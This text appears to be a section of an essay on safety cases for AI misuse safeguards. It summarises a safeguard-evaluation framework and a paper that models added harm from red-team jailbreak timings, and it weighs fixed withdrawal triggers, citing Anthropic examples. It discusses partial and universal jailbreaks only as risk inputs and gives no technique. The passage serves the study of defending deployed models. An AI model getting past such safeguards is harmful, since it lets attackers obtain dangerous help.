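After the repair, the developer has to be able to justify keeping the model available. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for building one:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
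2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders producing or checking some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

A partial defeat is new evidence under the third step. It is also a reason to bring forward the next reassessment.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. In the paper's example, the developer has to argue that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices who must work for at least two weeks and need many answers from the model.

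Suppose a novice needs $r$ answers and could use $Q$ a day from an unprotected model. That takes $r/Q$ days. The red team measures $E(r)$, the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after $t$ days without and with safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

The novice's chance of success is the same as before but comes later, and some novices will have given up by then. The harm that the model adds each year is

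$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \big(p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\big) f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $p_{\text{none}}$ the chance of success without the model, and $f_T$ the distribution of how long attackers keep trying. (One of the paper's printed formulas uses $p_{\text{pre}}$ where its definitions call for $p_{\text{none}}$.)

For example, a novice who needs 100 answers at five a day takes 20 days. If each answer also takes half a day of jailbreaking, the work takes 70 days in total. A partial defeat that halves the jailbreaking time reduces this to 45 days, and a universal jailbreak that takes five days to find reduces it to 25. If 10 per cent of attackers would persist for 70 days, 20 per cent for 45 and 50 per cent for 25, the partial defeat doubles the number who get all their answers, and the universal jailbreak multiplies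 it by five. A safety case with room for a threefold increase would still hold after the partial defeat but not after the universal jailbreak.

The jailbreak calls into question the premise that the red-team tests don't overstate how much time the safeguards add to an attack. If the red team had already found the technique, its figures include it and the argument doesn't change. If the team missed it, the estimate of $E(r)$ was too high and the developer has to recalculate the risk. The argument is weakened further if an amateur found in one evening what the red team had missed for months, because Clymer and colleagues also assume that red-teamers are on average more skilled than the novices. If that assumption is wrong, every measurement the team has made is in doubt.

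Another premise is that the safeguards in the running service are at least as strong as those tested. Anthropic's contractor platforms violated a premise of this kind, however good the classifiers were. The Next Web reports that the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", although its search found no clear misuse.

The argument also depends on how quickly the developer can make repairs, for which Clymer and colleagues allow one month. In their simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold. That leaves a comfortable margin, but the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts, which seems unlikely if the jailbreak becomes public. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain numbers. Anthropic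 has admitted that the jailbreaks it learned about privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

A month would be far too long for ransomware. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem. The developer in the invented case can't rely on repairing the system in time, so its argument depends mainly on the output classifier. If one variant beats that classifier half the time, the safety case fails immediately.

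### Fixed triggers for withdrawal

A developer could decide in advance which findings would make it withdraw a model. The main argument for deciding early is that people reason badly when a release or a lot of revenue is at stake. thezvi argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when a case seems not to count, because a company under pressure will find reasons to exclude it.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is an example. According to The Next Web, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed it for that reason or because the old wording had become inconvenient.

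Fixed thresholds can also lead developers to build safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company's earlier policy encouraged other developers to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that the stronger safeguards that policy required proved feasible.

The case against fixed triggers is that nobody can describe the next bypass in advance. A rule requiring withdrawal whenever Fable 5 wrote exploit code would have taken the model offline in June 2026 over an exploit that, according to Anthropic, eight other models could reproduce. A strict rule also gives the developer a reason to search less thoroughly for bypasses, and lets anyone who finds a minor one force a shutdown. Even thezvi accepts that rules sometimes have to become more lenient, since companies would otherwise never adopt strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them while a decision is pending.

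Clymer and colleagues base the trigger on estimated harm, which keeps developers from reacting to trivial bypasses. But the estimate depends on expert guesses about attackers, and a developer that wants to keep selling the model could choose optimistic guesses.

A better rule would set the first response and the deadline in advance, and leave the final decision open. The developer in the invented case could commit to restricting access within 24 hours if any variant gets working ransomware past every live layer in more than one test in ten. It would restore access only after an outsider had repeated the tests, and it would have to publish its reasons for any exception. The trigger would depend on a count that others can check. This rule wouldn't have settled whether the Fable 5 exploit was prohibited help, so developers would also need to publish precise definitions of what their safeguards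 are meant to stop.
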